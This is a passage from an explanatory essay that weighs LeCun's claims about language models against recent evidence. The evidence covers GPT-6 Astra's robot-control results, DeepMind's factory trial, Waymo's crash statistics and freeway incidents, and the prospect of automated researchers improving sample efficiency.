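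On real robots, general-purpose models are improving quickly. In June, Patel wrote that even millions of hours of demonstrations had not taught robots complex, open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialized models, as Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The model had no specialized robot training, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In one demonstration, it used a robot arm to copy a new task after receiving a single video of a person doing it. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

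Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The robotics company XDOF ran each task 30 times, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. The new model could tie a knot in a rope and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and Astra is too slow for many of them because it pauses for several seconds between movements.

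These results don't test LeCun's claim about text alone, because the models also learned from images, which he can reasonably say they needed. A direct test would train two large models on the same text, give only one of them images as well, and compare how quickly each learned to control a robot.

They are much harder to reconcile with another claim in his Brown slides, that generative models based on tokens "simply do not work" with complex, continuous data such as video. GPT-6.2 Astra can use a camera image well enough to tie a knot. LeCun was more cautious in Seoul. He accepted that language models can learn from images and video, but said they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). The failures with dishes and laundry are consistent with that, though clumsy hands and slow control could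 also explain them.

Specialized models can already be reliable at a fixed job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Patel expects expensive training to be worth the money for common, repetitive tasks like this one. The trial doesn't show how quickly the same robot would learn a different job.

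### Driving

LeCun also asks where his Level 5 car is, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. No such car exists, but Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week in the cities they serve. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026). In this limited setting, a system that learns far less efficiently than a teenager drives much more safely than most adults.

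Waymo's failures are the kind LeCun and Patel would expect. On 11 November, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). A new driver who had never met a police roadblock would probably understand it from general knowledge. Slow learning should do the most harm in rare situations like these, though a few incidents can't establish how often Waymo's cars misjudge them.

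Knoche suggests instead that the network in a car is too small. The computer in Tesla's current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many connections. If he is right, better computers in the cars should remove many of the strange failures without a new algorithm. Byrnes disagrees that size is the obstacle, so upgrading the computers would help show which of them is right.

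Both Waymo and Tesla train their systems inside world models, as LeCun recommends for robots. But their world models are generative simulators, and Waymo's produces the camera and laser readings that a car would receive. LeCun writes in his slides that a world model should not be a world simulator or a video generator. The companies' success supports his general idea of training inside world models but counts against his insistence on abstract prediction.

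### Could AI close the gap itself?

Patel says that AI companies plan to handle jobs that require constant learning by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. This assumes that a system can discover how to learn efficiently without being able to do so itself. Patel leaves open whether that is possible.

The October mathematics results make this assumption more believable, because inefficient learners found methods that human experts had missed. But mathematicians can check a proof with a program, while a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Automated researchers might also be held back by the inefficient learning they were trying to fix, since they would have to learn from a limited number of expensive experiments.

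Sample efficiency may still be one of the easier parts of AI research to automate. The experiments need little data, and a computer can score them by measuring how well the trained model predicts new text. Mandal and colleagues got their 13-fold saving with small models and about as many words as a child hears. An automated researcher could try thousands of variations at that scale and run large tests only on the few that worked. If one of them turned out to be the algorithm Byrnes is looking for, language models would have been part of the route to human-level AI, even if LeCun is right that they could never reach it by themselves.
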